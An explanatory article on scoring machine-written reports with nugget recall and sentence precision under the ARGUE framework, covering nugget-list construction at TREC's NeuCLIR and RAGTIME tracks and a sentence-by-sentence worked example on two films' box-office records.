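# Scoring machine-written reports with sentence precision and nugget recall

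## What is scored: reports, nuggets, sentences and citations

Sentence precision and nugget recall are two measures for grading long reports that AI systems write from source documents. For recall, a human assessor lists the facts, called "nuggets", that a good report should contain and counts how many the report gives correctly. For precision, the assessor checks the report's sentences against the documents they cite. A report can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

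The pairing of sentence precision with nugget recall comes from ARGUE (Automated Report Generation Under Evaluation), which Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues presented in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024). The US standards institute NIST uses it at TREC, the yearly Text REtrieval Conference, where research groups run their search and report systems on the same material and NIST's assessors grade the output. The organisers of two TREC tracks, as the conference's separate strands are called, have scored reports with ARGUE, first in a 2024 pilot at NeuCLIR and then in 2025 at its successor, RAGTIME.

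### Short answers and reports

A factoid question such as "Who invented the paper clip?" has one short answer, which a grader can mark right or wrong. *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) contrasts such questions with complex ones, such as how South American drug cartels laundered money through banks in Liechtenstein, which no single phrase can answer. The paper treats a complex question as a request for a collection of facts. For "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" it lists eight, including that he fought the Turks, impaled his opponents, inspired *Dracula* and lies in a monastery on an islet in Lake Snagov. An answer that gives six of these facts is better than one that gives three, but neither is simply right or wrong.

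A report in the ARGUE sense is a longer text that, in Mayfield and colleagues' definition, tries to satisfy a stated need for information by finding relevant documents in a collection, expressing what they contain, and citing them. The definition is a better fit for a report that informs an analyst than for one that offers its own analysis, because there is no document to cite for an original conclusion.

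### The parts of the evaluation

The system starts with a report request, which describes what someone wants to know, why, and how long the report can be. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a request from the NeuCLIR pilot by a Hollywood reporter writing about *Avengers: Endgame* and *Avatar*. The reporter needs to know when each film held the record as the highest-grossing film, and what its makers did to bring people back to the cinema. The limit is 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words.

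RAGTIME's requests follow the same pattern. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) prints one in full, in which an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America wants the theories about how and why the Incas built Machu Picchu. The request describes the person asking because the assessor must judge which facts matter to that person. RAGTIME's main task had fifty problem statements, and eleven of them came with two different backgrounds, which made 61 requests. TREC calls a statement of what somebody wants to find out a topic, and in these evaluations the request is the topic.

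The system must answer from a fixed document collection. The RAGTIME collection holds just over a million news articles in each of four languages (Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian), from August 2021 to July 2024, while the requests and reports are in English. Mayfield and colleagues rule out citing the open web so that researchers can compare systems across studies and over the years. They also assume that the documents are truthful, so an assessor who finds that a sentence agrees with its source doesn't need to check it further. Because systems can cite only the collection, ARGUE treats a true fact much like an invented one if no document in the collection contains it.

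A report is a series of sentences, each with zero or more citations. Each citation links one sentence to one document. The system that writes the report marks where each sentence begins and ends, because precision depends on the number of sentences and sentence-splitting software can miscount them.

The assessor has a list of nuggets, which the system does not see when it writes the report. In ARGUE, a nugget is a question together with its acceptable answers and, for each answer, the documents that support it. For the Hollywood request, one of Mayfield and colleagues' nuggets is the question of when *Endgame* became the highest-grossing film. "2019" and "July 2019" are both acceptable answers, each with its own list of documents. Their example report has a sentence that gives the date as July 2019 and cites a document on the list for that answer, so the report earns the nugget.

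A run is one system's output for all the requests in an evaluation, and a team may enter several. RAGTIME received 61 report runs in 2025, which happens to equal the number of requests. NIST hires and trains people to grade the runs. Most of these assessors are retired intelligence analysts, according to Soboroff and Awad (2026) in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall come from the study of search engines. In a search of a news archive, precision is the share of the returned articles that are relevant to the query, and recall is the share of the relevant articles in the archive that the search returned.

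| What the search returns | Relevant articles among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 articles | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 1 article | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| all 1,000 articles | 10 | 10/1,000 = 0.01 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

It is easy to maximize either precision or recall if the other is ignored. A search that returns the whole archive has perfect recall but is useless. People also differ in which measure they care about. The textbook chapter that Stanford NLP hosts contrasts web surfers, who want a first page full of good results, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who will read many irrelevant results to avoid missing anything.

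In search, an article is either relevant or not, and both fractions have the same numerator. In the first row, that numerator is the six relevant articles.

### Why a report needs two units

To apply precision and recall to a report, one has to decide what to count. For recall, one can count facts: the assessor lists the required facts, and the number of facts on the list is the denominator. *DoGMaTiQ*, a 2026 paper on generating nuggets automatically, describes nugget recall as the most intuitive way to use such a list.

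The same idea fails for precision, because the denominator would be the number of facts in the report, and nobody can count those reliably. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003) describes a trial at NIST in which assessors tried to list every fact in a system's response and found the job unworkable. Her example is a fragment saying that the actor Christopher Reeve "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of" *Rear Window*, which might contain one fact or four (he stars in a film, it is a remake, ABC is showing it, it is on on Sunday). Two careful people could count differently and get different precision scores. Voorhees instead used the length of the response as a crude substitute for the number of facts.

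Even if someone counted the facts in a report, they would still have to decide which ones to call wrong. A fact missing from the assessor's list may be good material that another assessor would have included. Mayfield and colleagues argue that a nugget is an opinion about what the report needs, just as the relevance of a document to a query is an opinion. They recommend not penalizing a report for a sentence that accurately reflects its citation, even when the sentence matches no nugget.

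Scoring sentences avoids both problems. The number of sentences is known as soon as the system submits the report, and an assessor can check each one by reading the document it cites, without deciding what a complete report would contain. ARGUE therefore measures recall over nuggets and precision over sentences. The drawback is that sentences are a coarse unit. A sentence may make two claims of which the source supports only one, and the assessor must still judge the sentence as a whole. Mayfield and colleagues allow smaller units where an evaluation needs them.

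Precision counts sentences and recall counts nuggets, so the two fractions have different numerators. Lin and Demner-Fushman give an example of a single sentence about the Cassini space probe that contains three nuggets. In the example report on *Avatar*, three consecutive sentences about the film's return to Chinese cinemas together earn credit for one nugget.

Precision also has a slightly different meaning in ARGUE than in search. In search, it falls when the results include things the user did not want, whereas in ARGUE it falls when sentences lack the support of a source. A report full of correctly cited trivia could therefore score a perfect 1.0. The length limit is mainly what discourages such padding, since every sentence of trivia leaves less room for nuggets.

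### Four questions about a report

Mayfield and colleagues start from four questions that an evaluation should put to every report:

1. Does it include the information in the collection that the request calls for?
2. Does it express that information accurately?
3. Does it cite the collection appropriately?
4. Does the information fit together into a useful form?

The two measures together address the first three questions. Nugget recall mainly addresses the first, but it also depends on accuracy and citation, because a report earns a nugget only if its answer is correct and cites a document that supports it. Sentence precision checks accuracy and citation in the rest of the report, including content that no assessor thought to ask for.

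Neither measure covers the fourth question, which concerns fluency and coherence. Mayfield and colleagues call it crucial but leave it to others, because it already has a long literature and current systems do not seem to struggle with it. Soboroff and Awad point out that a report would therefore get the same score if its sentences were put in random order. They also note that assessors check only whether the cited document supports a sentence, not whether other documents support it or whether it is true, so a correct sentence with the wrong citation fails.

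### Where nuggets come from

Evaluators were checking texts against lists of required content more than twenty years before ARGUE. In 2001, NIST began evaluating automatic summaries at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). Harman and Over describe the method in *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (2004). Retired information analysts wrote summaries of sets of about ten documents. A judge went through one of these human summaries roughly clause by clause, marked the sentences in the system's summary that shared each clause's content, and rated how much of the clause they expressed, from all of it to none. The average over the clauses was the coverage score. DUC therefore already used different units for the two texts, clauses for the human summary and sentences for the system's. In its slides for the 2002 round, NIST (2002) labelled coverage as recall and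 had the judges separately rate the relevance of material that appeared only in the system's summary.

The weak point was the human summary, which varied with the analyst who wrote it. Harman and Over compare two analysts' summaries of the same articles on military air crashes. One is a general paragraph on how the press reports crashes, and the other is a list of aircraft types and years. In a sample of twenty document sets, swapping one analyst's 50-word summary for another's changed a system's coverage score by almost half on average. The ranking of the systems was steadier because averaging over many document sets smoothed out much of the difference. Most systems that did better against one set of summaries also did better against the other.

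Voorhees changed both the list and how assessors judged responses against it. In a pilot with 25 questions of the type "What is mold?", assessors listed "information nuggets", each defined as "a fact for which the assessor could make a binary decision" about whether a response contained it. They also marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good answer must have them. Two assessors judged every question independently, and their rankings of the eight runs differed only in the order of two runs with nearly equal scores. This is the main early evidence that lists based on assessors' opinions can rank systems consistently, though it comes from only eight runs. TREC's question answering track adopted the method the same year.

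*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) deals with disagreement between human writers by using several human summaries of the same documents. Its Pyramid Method breaks the summaries into "summary content units", none longer than a clause, and weights each unit by the number of summaries in which it appears. In four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, the accusation against two Libyans appears in all four and has weight 4, while the date of the indictment appears in three and has weight 3. A system earns more for facts that more of the writers included. The method is laborious because Nenkova and Passonneau found that they needed at least five human summaries of the same documents to get stable scores.

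Mayfield and colleagues trace their nuggets to the Pyramid Method, although Voorhees had used the word in print a year earlier. They object that older schemes treated an invented claim the same as a harmless extra, since neither matched anything on the list, and that those schemes ignored citations. ARGUE therefore ties each nugget to the documents that attest it and checks each sentence against its own citations. Lawrie and colleagues followed this design in both TREC tracks. In RAGTIME they report the results as nugget coverage and sentence support. Sentence support is a simpler measure than ARGUE's original sentence precision.

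## How the nugget list is made and recall is computed

Before anyone can compute recall, an assessor has to decide what a good report would contain. Mayfield and colleagues say the assessor can either search the collection and note the important facts in the results, or first decide what the report should cover and then look for documents that contain it. They also suggest writing a model report, from which the assessor can draw the questions.

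The model report for the Hollywood request has five sentences, and the nugget list has one question for each. The table below gives the questions with their main acceptable answers and, after each answer, the number of documents that attest it.

| Question | Acceptable answers (documents) |
|---|---|
| 1. When did *Avatar* first become the highest-grossing film? | 2010 (1) |
| 2. When did *Endgame* become the highest-grossing film? | 2019 (7); July 2019 (3); July 20, 2019 (1); July 21, 2019 (1) |
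| 3. What did studio executives do to *Endgame* to get it there? | Added six minutes of footage (1); additional footage at the end of the film (1) |
| 4. When did *Avatar* retake the title? | 2021 (6); March 2021 (5); March 13, 2021 (3); two years after *Endgame* took it (1) |
| 5. What event led to *Avatar* retaking it? | Re-release in mainland China (8); return to theaters in China (1) |

Each answer has its own set of documents because some documents are more detailed than others. Seven documents give the year *Endgame* took the record, but only one gives July 20. (July 21, the date in Taiwan, is also acceptable.) A report that gives July 20 and cites that document earns the nugget. If it cites a document that gives only the year, it doesn't earn the nugget, even though the date is right.

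The assessor therefore has to find, as far as possible, every document that supports each answer. Nobody can read millions of articles, so Mayfield and colleagues list three shortcuts. The assessor can search with any available tools, read only the documents that several systems ranked near the top (pooling), or use a classifier that suggests documents and learns from each judgment (active learning). They think a missing nugget does little harm, but a missing answer or document is more serious. Researchers who reuse the list have no assessor to check an unfamiliar citation, so a sound report can lose credit for a nugget because it cites a document the assessor missed.

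The NeuCLIR data show how easily this could happen. Assessors read the documents that reports had cited as well as those that the track's search judgments had marked as relevant. Across the three languages, they found nuggets in 1,802 documents that also had a search judgment, and 1,106 of those documents had been judged "non-relevant". Documents of slight value count as non-relevant in the search task, but a passing mention is enough to attest an answer.

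A long nugget list takes a lot of work to judge, while on a list of five, each nugget changes the score by 0.2. Mayfield and colleagues advise assessors to keep the number of nuggets manageable, which they admit rules out some requests that real users would make.

### The recall formula

For one report, with repeats counted once:

recall = nuggets that the report answers correctly with a supporting citation ÷ nuggets on the list

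The 16-sentence example report on the two films answers questions 2, 3 and 5 but gives neither date for *Avatar*, so its recall is 3/5 = 0.6. Its three sentences on the Chinese re-release add only one to the numerator because repeats don't count. This rule dates from the first use of nuggets, in Voorhees's 2003 pilot, where assessors marked a nugget once however often a response contained it. Without the rule, a system could raise its score by saying the same thing in different words.

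Question 3 illustrates the rule about citations. An early sentence in the report mentions that Marvel re-released *Endgame* with additional content, but it earns no credit because it has no citation. Two sentences later, the report describes scenes added after the end credits and cites the document that supports that answer, so it gets the nugget.

RAGTIME determines which nuggets a report covers in two steps. Assessors first mark which nuggets each sentence mentions, and a nugget then counts as covered only if the cited documents support the sentence that mentions it. The second step can remove every nugget from a report, as it did in the judgments that TREC released for a run by a team called WueRAG. For a request about Disney films, the run produced a seven-sentence report in which assessors found two nuggets: that the 2019 version of *The Lion King* earned more than a billion dollars,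 and that *The Little Mermaid* set off a debate over the casting of Ariel. They also found that the cited documents supported none of the seven sentences, so the report covered neither nugget.

The same run's report on Saharan dust storms lost less. An unsupported sentence said the dust affected the United States, Florida and the Caribbean. The next sentence, which had support, named the Caribbean again, so the report got credit for the nugget on which parts of the Americas the dust reaches. The report lost the separate nugget on which parts of the US the dust reaches, because only the unsupported sentence mentioned Florida.

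A run's recall is the average of its reports' recalls over all requests. Every request therefore has the same weight, no matter how many nuggets are on its list.

### Weights

Some nuggets matter more than others, and assessors have long marked them as vital or okay. Walden, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-ARGUE*, present a program in which a language model makes ARGUE's judgments, and it can compute a weighted recall:

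weighted recall = total weight of the nuggets the report earns ÷ total weight of the nuggets on the list

A vital nugget has a weight of 1.0 and an okay nugget 0.5. If the assessor had marked the three dates in the film example as vital and the other two nuggets as okay, the list's total weight would be 4.0. The example report has one date and both okay nuggets, so its recall would be 2.0/4.0 = 0.5 instead of 0.6.

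In Voorhees's pilot, by contrast, recall counted only vital nuggets, so okay nuggets did not affect a system's recall. This rule caused problems over the next three years of TREC's question answering track. *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) describes a 2005 question about the F-16 fighter whose only vital nugget was that the first F-16s were built in 1974. Any answer without that fact scored zero, however good the rest of it was. Between two and five questions each year had a single vital nugget, and many more had two. The median score was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. On those questions, at least half the systems scored zero, so the scores could not distinguish between them.

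Giving okay nuggets half weight avoids most of these zeros, but a report then loses recall for omitting an okay nugget, which by definition a good report may leave out. In the NeuCLIR overview, Lawrie and colleagues define nugget recall as a plain proportion of the questions, although assessors had labelled each one "ok" or "vital".

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) labels nuggets as must-have, should-have or "avoid". An "avoid" nugget is information that is wrong or off-topic, and a response loses credit for including it. ARGUE has less need for this label because it checks each sentence against the sources it cites, and a false answer to a nugget question doesn't earn the nugget.

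### Questions with several answers, or none

Some questions have several distinct correct answers. Auto-ARGUE lets the assessor choose between an OR nugget, for which any one answer is enough, and an AND nugget, for which the report must give all of them. It checks each sentence for answers and then combines them across the whole report, so the answers to an AND nugget can be in different sentences.

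In RAGTIME every nugget was an OR nugget. One of its questions asks for the critical aspects of the digital nomad lifestyle, and the acceptable answers include work-life balance, access to healthcare and adaptability to new cultures. A report that names only healthcare gets the same credit as a report that names all three. With an AND nugget, a report that names two of the three would get nothing. Neither type gives partial credit, so an assessor who wants to reward a fuller answer has to split the question into several nuggets.

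Sometimes a request asks for information that the collection does not contain. Mayfield and colleagues would let the assessor create a nugget for that information, with an empty set of answers, and reward a report for stating that the information is missing. This is sensible because a system would otherwise gain more by guessing than by admitting that it found nothing. However, the idea has had little testing. Walden and colleagues ran Auto-ARGUE on the NeuCLIR reports and treated every nugget there as answerable, so the program never had to judge a statement that information was missing.

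Some NeuCLIR questions had no answer in some languages. The organizers assigned every request to the Chinese, Persian and Russian collections separately, and a fact in the Chinese news may be absent from the Persian news. On average, 2.57 questions per request had no answer in Chinese, 3.45 in Persian and 0.86 in Russian. The Persian list averaged 13.8 questions, so if the unanswerable ones were left in the denominator, even a perfect Persian report could reach only about 75% recall.

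### Questions or statements

Older nugget lists consisted of short statements. For example, Lin and Demner-Fushman reproduce a list for AARP, the American association for older people, that includes "Largest seniors organization" and "Membership eligibility is 50+". Many current tools still use statements, but Mayfield and colleagues chose questions with answers because they wanted data that a program could reuse for years, as search researchers reuse old relevance judgments.

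*DoGMaTiQ* makes the fullest case for writing nuggets as questions. In one of its examples, one document may give the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 meters. Written as statements, these look like two nuggets, and a report that gives the height could earn credit twice or miss half the credit, depending on the judge. Written as a question, they are one nugget with two acceptable answers. The AARP list has a more obvious duplicate, since it contains both "Receives millions for product endorsements" and "Receives millions from product endorsements".

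Writing nuggets as questions makes duplicates easier to spot but doesn't prevent them. RAGTIME's assessors wrote both "What did studies show about Tai Chi's health benefit?" and "What have studies shown about Tai Chi's health benefit?" for the same request, and one report sentence matched both. Such duplicates give one fact double weight. The choice of nugget list also affects how systems rank. *Conversational Gold* (2025), which evaluates conversational search systems, ranked the same systems by recall against different nugget sets, and the rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.731 when duplicates were left in.

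Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same runs agree. It is the number of pairs of runs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score -1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Lin and Demner-Fushman note that researchers usually consider a value above 0.8 good and aim for 0.9.

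*DoGMaTiQ* also argues that statement lists are too lenient and give systems scores that are too close together. Its evidence comes from lists written by language models. These lists differ in how the model selected the facts as well as in their form, so it is hard to say how much the form matters. Another advantage of the question-and-answer form is that a question and its answers can be in different languages, but assessors at TREC wrote both in English.

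One drawback of question nuggets is that the assessor has to anticipate the acceptable answers, whereas a statement nugget needs only a yes-or-no judgment. In NeuCLIR, assessors could mark a sentence as giving an "other answer" when its answer to the question was not on the list. RAGTIME's judgments have the same option, and in the WueRAG file assessors used it for most requests, sometimes several times in one report.

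### Answers that are hard to match

The simplest difficulty is the precision of dates. If the list accepts "June" for an event that took place on 26 June, a judge who looks only for "June" would accept a report that wrongly gives "12 June". Mayfield and colleagues remedy this by also putting "26 June" on the list, so that the judge can tell a more specific correct answer from a more specific wrong one. The film example does this with its year, month and day.

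Conflicting figures are harder. Two articles on an earthquake may give different death tolls because one appeared a week later or relied on another agency. Mayfield and colleagues borrow the "hopper" from summarization research. A hopper holds differing descriptions of the same thing as one item. Whether to use one depends on the request. For a general report on the earthquake, the assessor can put both figures in one hopper and accept either. For a report on how news services covered the earthquake, the reader may want to know how the figures differ, so each figure needs its own nugget.

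A sentence that answers several questions at once complicates the bookkeeping but nothing else, since the assessor just records every match.

The method is limited in the reverse case, in which one nugget needs several sentences. Questions with short answers suit simple facts better than explanations, such as why a policy failed, where the answer may emerge only from a paragraph. Mayfield and colleagues hope that later work will handle such nuggets with complex questions whose answers combine several documents. NeuCLIR's assessors instead revised their questions until each asked for one thing and a phrase could answer it. Auto-ARGUE's AND nuggets help when the answer is a list spread over several sentences, but each sentence must still contain a complete item. As a result, nugget lists lean towards names, dates and short descriptions, and recall is a weak measure of how well a report explains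 anything.

### How NeuCLIR and RAGTIME made their lists

NeuCLIR's assessors wrote most of the nugget list before they saw any machine-written reports. They began with topics from the track's search task and added a background and a detailed problem statement. Each assessor then wrote an example report by hand, decided which questions a good report would need to answer, and recorded the answers already found.

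In the second round, after the teams had submitted their runs, assessors revised the questions and labelled them "ok" or "vital". They also read all the relevant and cited documents to add answers and link them to their sources. Then they matched report sentences to questions, while the assessment tool hid whether each sentence had citations so that a missing citation would not influence the judgment of its content.

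The organizers learned to take this care from problems in their development data, which assessors had typed into a shared document. Some questions asked two things at once, and some answers had no documents attached, so the organizers released the data with a warning. For the evaluation, they ran two quality checks on the questions. The final lists had about 14 questions per request in each language. Assessors developed 59 requests but had time to assess reports for only 20 or 21 of them in each language.

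RAGTIME needed a different procedure because its documents were in four languages and no single assessor could read them all. Pairs of assessors wrote the requests. They kept a request only if they found vital nuggets in at least two languages and found at least ten documents with vital or okay nuggets.

After the runs were submitted, assessors read the documents that the reports cited and those that the search systems ranked highest. They marked each useful fact the first time they found it and wrote it in English so that colleagues who could not read the original could use it. Next, assessors decided which broad questions a good report should answer for this particular reader, picked the facts that addressed them, and turned those facts into nuggets. The whole list therefore reflected a single view of what the report should contain. They then checked 24,399 report sentences against the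 nuggets and found that 9,485 mentioned at least one.

RAGTIME's dry run, a rehearsal before the main task, shows what choosing the questions contributes. In the dry run, the assessors stopped after marking passages, and a language model turned the passages into questions. It produced 146.1 questions per request on average, compared with 16.0 in the main task, where assessors wrote them. Reports in the dry run could have at most 2,000 characters, which leaves under 14 characters per question for 146 questions and 125 for 16. No report could have scored well on the longer lists, and a low score would have been little evidence of whether the system had picked the right facts. Lawrie and colleagues note that anyone who writes a report must judge what to leave out, which the model did not do in the dry run.

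The two tracks also wrote their questions at different stages, which affects what recall means. In NeuCLIR, a question could reach the list even if every system missed the answer. In RAGTIME, the facts came mainly from documents that the systems had cited or ranked highly, so a fact that every system overlooked was unlikely to become a nugget. RAGTIME's recall is therefore closer to the share of the systems' combined findings that a report covers than to the share of what the collection contains. This does not disadvantage any one system in the ranking, but it could make the systems as a group look better than they are, and it could be unfair to a later system that finds something new.

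### Nuggets as opinion

Mayfield and colleagues also use their comparison of nuggets with relevance in search to answer the objection that two competent assessors will write different nugget lists for the same request. Assessors disagree too much about relevance for it to be a matter of fact, so search researchers accept the opinion of the person who wrote the topic. This means the same person should come back to judge the results, perhaps months later. RAGTIME could only approximate this, by assigning nugget matching to assessors who had worked on the topic in an earlier phase, though not always to those who had written its nuggets.

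The defence works only if the better systems would still rank highest with a different assessor's opinion. Lin and Demner-Fushman tested part of this by asking nine people, a mix of graduate students and volunteers from the field, to relabel the nuggets from three years of TREC questions as vital or okay. They rescored every run with each person's labels and compared the new rankings with the official ones. The average Kendall's tau was 0.896 for 2003, 0.920 for 2004 and 0.884 for 2005. The lowest value for any one assessor was 0.841.

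These values are high, but Lin and Demner-Fushman did not find them reassuring, because there is no reason to treat NIST's assessor as more correct than the other nine. They proposed weighting each nugget by the number of assessors who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. Rankings from these pooled weights agreed better with the individual assessors, at 0.927 to 0.941 on average. Part of that gain arises because the pool included each assessor's own labels. Adding a second assessor improved agreement significantly, but adding more made no significant difference.

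The ten people in that study disagreed about which facts were important, but they all worked from the same list and could not add or drop any. Voorhees's pilot tested the harder case, in which two assessors each wrote their own list for every question. The runs ranked almost identically under the two assessors' lists, with a tau of 0.93, but their scores changed more. Every run scored higher with the second assessor's lists than with the question author's, and the top run rose from 0.688 to 0.757. These scores combine recall with a length penalty, but the same caution applies to recall. A figure such as 0.6 means little by itself, and only systems scored on the same list can be safely compared.

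Different nugget lists can produce similar system rankings largely because scores are averaged over many requests. *DoGMaTiQ* compares assessors' lists with lists written by models and finds that scores on a single request vary widely from one list to another, even where the overall rankings agree. It cites an estimate that ten requests are enough for a good correlation. Nugget recall is therefore much less reliable for finding out why a system failed on one request than for ranking 50 runs across many requests.

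In NeuCLIR, assessors reviewed their own nugget lists. When a report sentence matched no question, the assessor could mark it as another crucial nugget, meaning that the list should have included it. Among the sentences supported by their citations, there were 1.57 of these per report for Chinese, 1.89 for Persian and 0.55 for Russian. Another two to four sentences per report were on topic but not necessary. These are counts of sentences rather than missing questions, since several reports may have contained the same missing fact. But by the assessors' own judgment, a typical Chinese or Persian report had one or two essential statements that didn't count toward its recall.

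## How sentences are judged and precision is computed

Nugget recall does not count sentences that match no nugget, which were the majority in RAGTIME's main task. Precision covers them too. To compute it, an assessor answers a set of yes-or-no questions about each sentence, which Mayfield and colleagues arrange as a decision tree. Every path through the tree ends in one of eight outcomes, each of which is a reward, a penalty or neutral.

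### The decision tree

The tree has eight questions:

1. Does the sentence have a citation?
2. Is the cited document relevant to the request?
3. Does the document support the sentence?
4. Does the sentence answer a nugget question?
5. Does the sentence say that some information is missing?
6. Did the assessor list that information as missing?
7. Does the sentence need a citation?
8. Is this the first time the report makes the claim?

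No sentence needs all eight answers. If a sentence has a citation, the assessor judges relevance, support and nuggets. If it has no citation, the assessor decides whether it should have one and whether the report has already made the same claim. The questions about missing information apply only to sentences that report a gap in the collection.

| Outcome | The sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cites a document that does not support it | penalty |
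| 2 | has a citation that supports it, but answers no nugget question | neutral |
| 3 | has a citation that supports it, and answers a nugget question | reward |
| 4 | has no citation and needs none | neutral |
| 5 | needs a citation, has none, and makes the claim for the first time | penalty |
| 6 | needs a citation, has none, and repeats an earlier claim | neutral |
| 7 | says that information is missing, but the assessor did not list it as missing | penalty |
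| 8 | says that information is missing, and the assessor listed it as missing | reward |

A rewarded sentence adds one to both the numerator and the denominator of precision. A penalized sentence adds one only to the denominator, and a neutral sentence adds to neither. Mayfield and colleagues do not treat these rules as fixed, and whoever runs an ARGUE evaluation chooses the size of rewards and penalties.

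Because repeats are neutral, a report that makes the same uncited claim five times is penalized only once. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which applies ARGUE to systems that work from several media, explains that a sentence repeating earlier information does not need its own citation.

A program can check whether a sentence has a citation without any judgment. In Auto-ARGUE, Walden and colleagues also look up relevance, counting a document as relevant if it attests an answer to at least one nugget. A language model answers the questions about support, nuggets, the need for a citation and repetition.

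NeuCLIR's assessors used slightly different labels. If a sentence matched no nugget question, they could mark it as containing an irrelevant fact or choose "No nugget found", which covered sentences without facts and sentences whose facts had already appeared in the report. ARGUE separates these introductions and repeats, but combining them is harmless as long as both are neutral.

### Why a supported extra fact is neutral

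Suppose a report has four rewarded sentences and one penalized sentence, so its precision is 4/5 = 0.8. The system then adds ten sentences about the films' casts, all with sound citations, that no assessor had asked for. Counting them as errors would lower precision to 4/15 = 0.27, even though they are accurate. Counting them as successes would raise it to 14/15 = 0.93, so the system could obscure its error by adding easy material. Leaving them out keeps precision at 0.8, so the report is neither penalized for accurate sentences outside one assessor's choice of nuggets nor rewarded for trivia.

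Assessors still have to check these sentences, because extra facts are penalized if the cited source does not support them. Mayfield and colleagues expect this checking to be the slowest part of a manual evaluation. Assessors already have a list of answers and documents for each nugget, but they can check an unexpected fact only by reading the cited document.

### Introductions and summaries

Mayfield and colleagues name three kinds of sentence that need no citation: introductions, background that restates the request, and summaries of other sentences that have citations. A reader can check a summary by following the citations in the sentences it summarizes. If scoring penalized these sentences, a system could raise its precision by deleting its opening and transitions, which would make the report worse to read.

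The exemption doesn't affect recall, since an uncited sentence earns no nugget anyway. For precision, someone must decide which sentences contain a substantive claim, and Mayfield and colleagues accept that this may depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A system may escape a penalty for a doubtful claim in its introduction if the assessor reads the sentence as background.

### Claims that information is missing

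A report may state that the collection lacks some information. For the Hollywood request, it might state that no article gives the amount Marvel spent on the re-release of *Endgame*. The statement earns a reward if the assessor listed that information as missing, and a penalty otherwise.

This is harsher than the treatment of extra facts. An accurate extra fact is neutral, but an accurate statement about a gap is penalized if the assessor did not think of the gap. One reason is practical, since a single document can confirm a fact, whereas confirming a gap would mean searching the whole collection. The rule also discourages a system from reporting that information does not exist when its own search merely failed to find it. But it can also penalize a cautious system for being open about what it could not find.

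### The film report, sentence by sentence

The example report on *Avengers: Endgame* and *Avatar* has 16 sentences. The table summarizes each one and gives the outcome that Mayfield and colleagues assign to it. D1 to D14 are the documents that attest the nugget answers.

| | What the sentence says | Citation | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both films are among the highest-grossing in history | none | 4 | neutral |
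| 2 | *Endgame* passed *Avatar*, with $2.787 billion | D12 | 2 | neutral |
| 3 | The announcement came in July 2019 | D13 | 3 (nugget 2) | reward |
| 4 | Marvel used several strategies to bring people back | none | 4 | neutral |
| 5 | One was a re-release with additional content | none | 6 | neutral |
| 6 | Marvel's president confirmed plans for unseen footage | D101 | 2 | neutral |
| 7 | The new scenes came after the end credits | D14 | 3 (nugget 3) | reward |
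| 8 | The aim was to attract old and new audiences | none | 6 | neutral |
| 9 | *Avatar* also made a comeback | none | 4 | neutral |
| 10 | It took $8 million in one day in China | D2 | 3 (nugget 5) | reward |
| 11 | The Chinese re-release put it back on top | D1 | 3 (nugget 5) | reward |
| 12 | The pandemic had delayed rival films | D2 | 3 (nugget 5) | reward |
| 13 | Each film held the record at some point | none | 4 | neutral |
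| 14 | Marvel added content to sell more tickets | none | 6 | neutral |
| 15 | *Avatar* profited from the pandemic delays | none | 6 | neutral |
| 16 | These moves aimed to raise revenue | none | 4 | neutral |

Five sentences earn a reward and none costs a penalty. The other eleven are neutral: five that need no citation, four uncited repeats, and two with sound citations for facts outside the nugget list. So:

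precision = 5 ÷ (16 − 11) = 5/5 = 1.0

The same report has a recall of only 0.6, since three of the five rewarded sentences answer the same question.

The two neutral sentences with citations are neutral for different reasons. Sentence 6 cites D101, which attests no nugget. Sentence 2 cites D12, which attests a nugget, the date *Endgame* took the record. But the sentence gives the film's revenue instead, so it answers no question on the list.

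Nine of the report's 16 sentences have no citation, and its precision depends on how the assessor treats them, so a score of 1.0 does not mean that somebody verified the whole report.

The four uncited repeats matter most. Mayfield and colleagues penalize an uncited claim the first time it occurs, and sentence 5 is the first in the report to mention that Marvel re-released *Endgame* with extra content. A strict assessor would give it Outcome 5, and precision would be 5/6 = 0.83. The paper is unclear about this because it attributes the lack of penalties to no sentence having Outcome 1 or 7, and does not mention Outcome 5. If all four sentences counted as errors, precision would be 5/9 = 0.56.

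It can also be hard to tell a repeat from a sentence that needs no citation. In the example, sentence 8, on the aim of Marvel's approach, counts as a repeat, while sentence 16, on the aim of both studios' moves, counts as needing no citation. The choice of label doesn't affect the score as long as both are neutral, but it would under a stricter rule.

The strictest option keeps every sentence in the denominator and counts only those with a supporting citation in the numerator. Seven sentences have one, the five with nuggets plus sentences 2 and 6, so the score would be 7/16 = 0.44. Precision therefore ranges from 0.44 to 1.0 depending on the option chosen, although the report, the documents and the assessor's reading of them are the same.

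### Competing definitions

ARGUE produces judgments and leaves the choice of measure open, so evaluations that use it have computed precision in different ways.

In Mayfield and colleagues' formula, the denominator is the number of sentences left after removing those that need no citation and those that properly cite information outside the nuggets. The numerator is the number of sentences with accurate citations plus, optionally, those credited for rightly having none. Taken literally, the formula gives the film report a numerator of seven and a denominator of five, for an impossible precision of 1.4. The worked example shows the intended calculation, which removes sentences 2 and 6 from the numerator as well.

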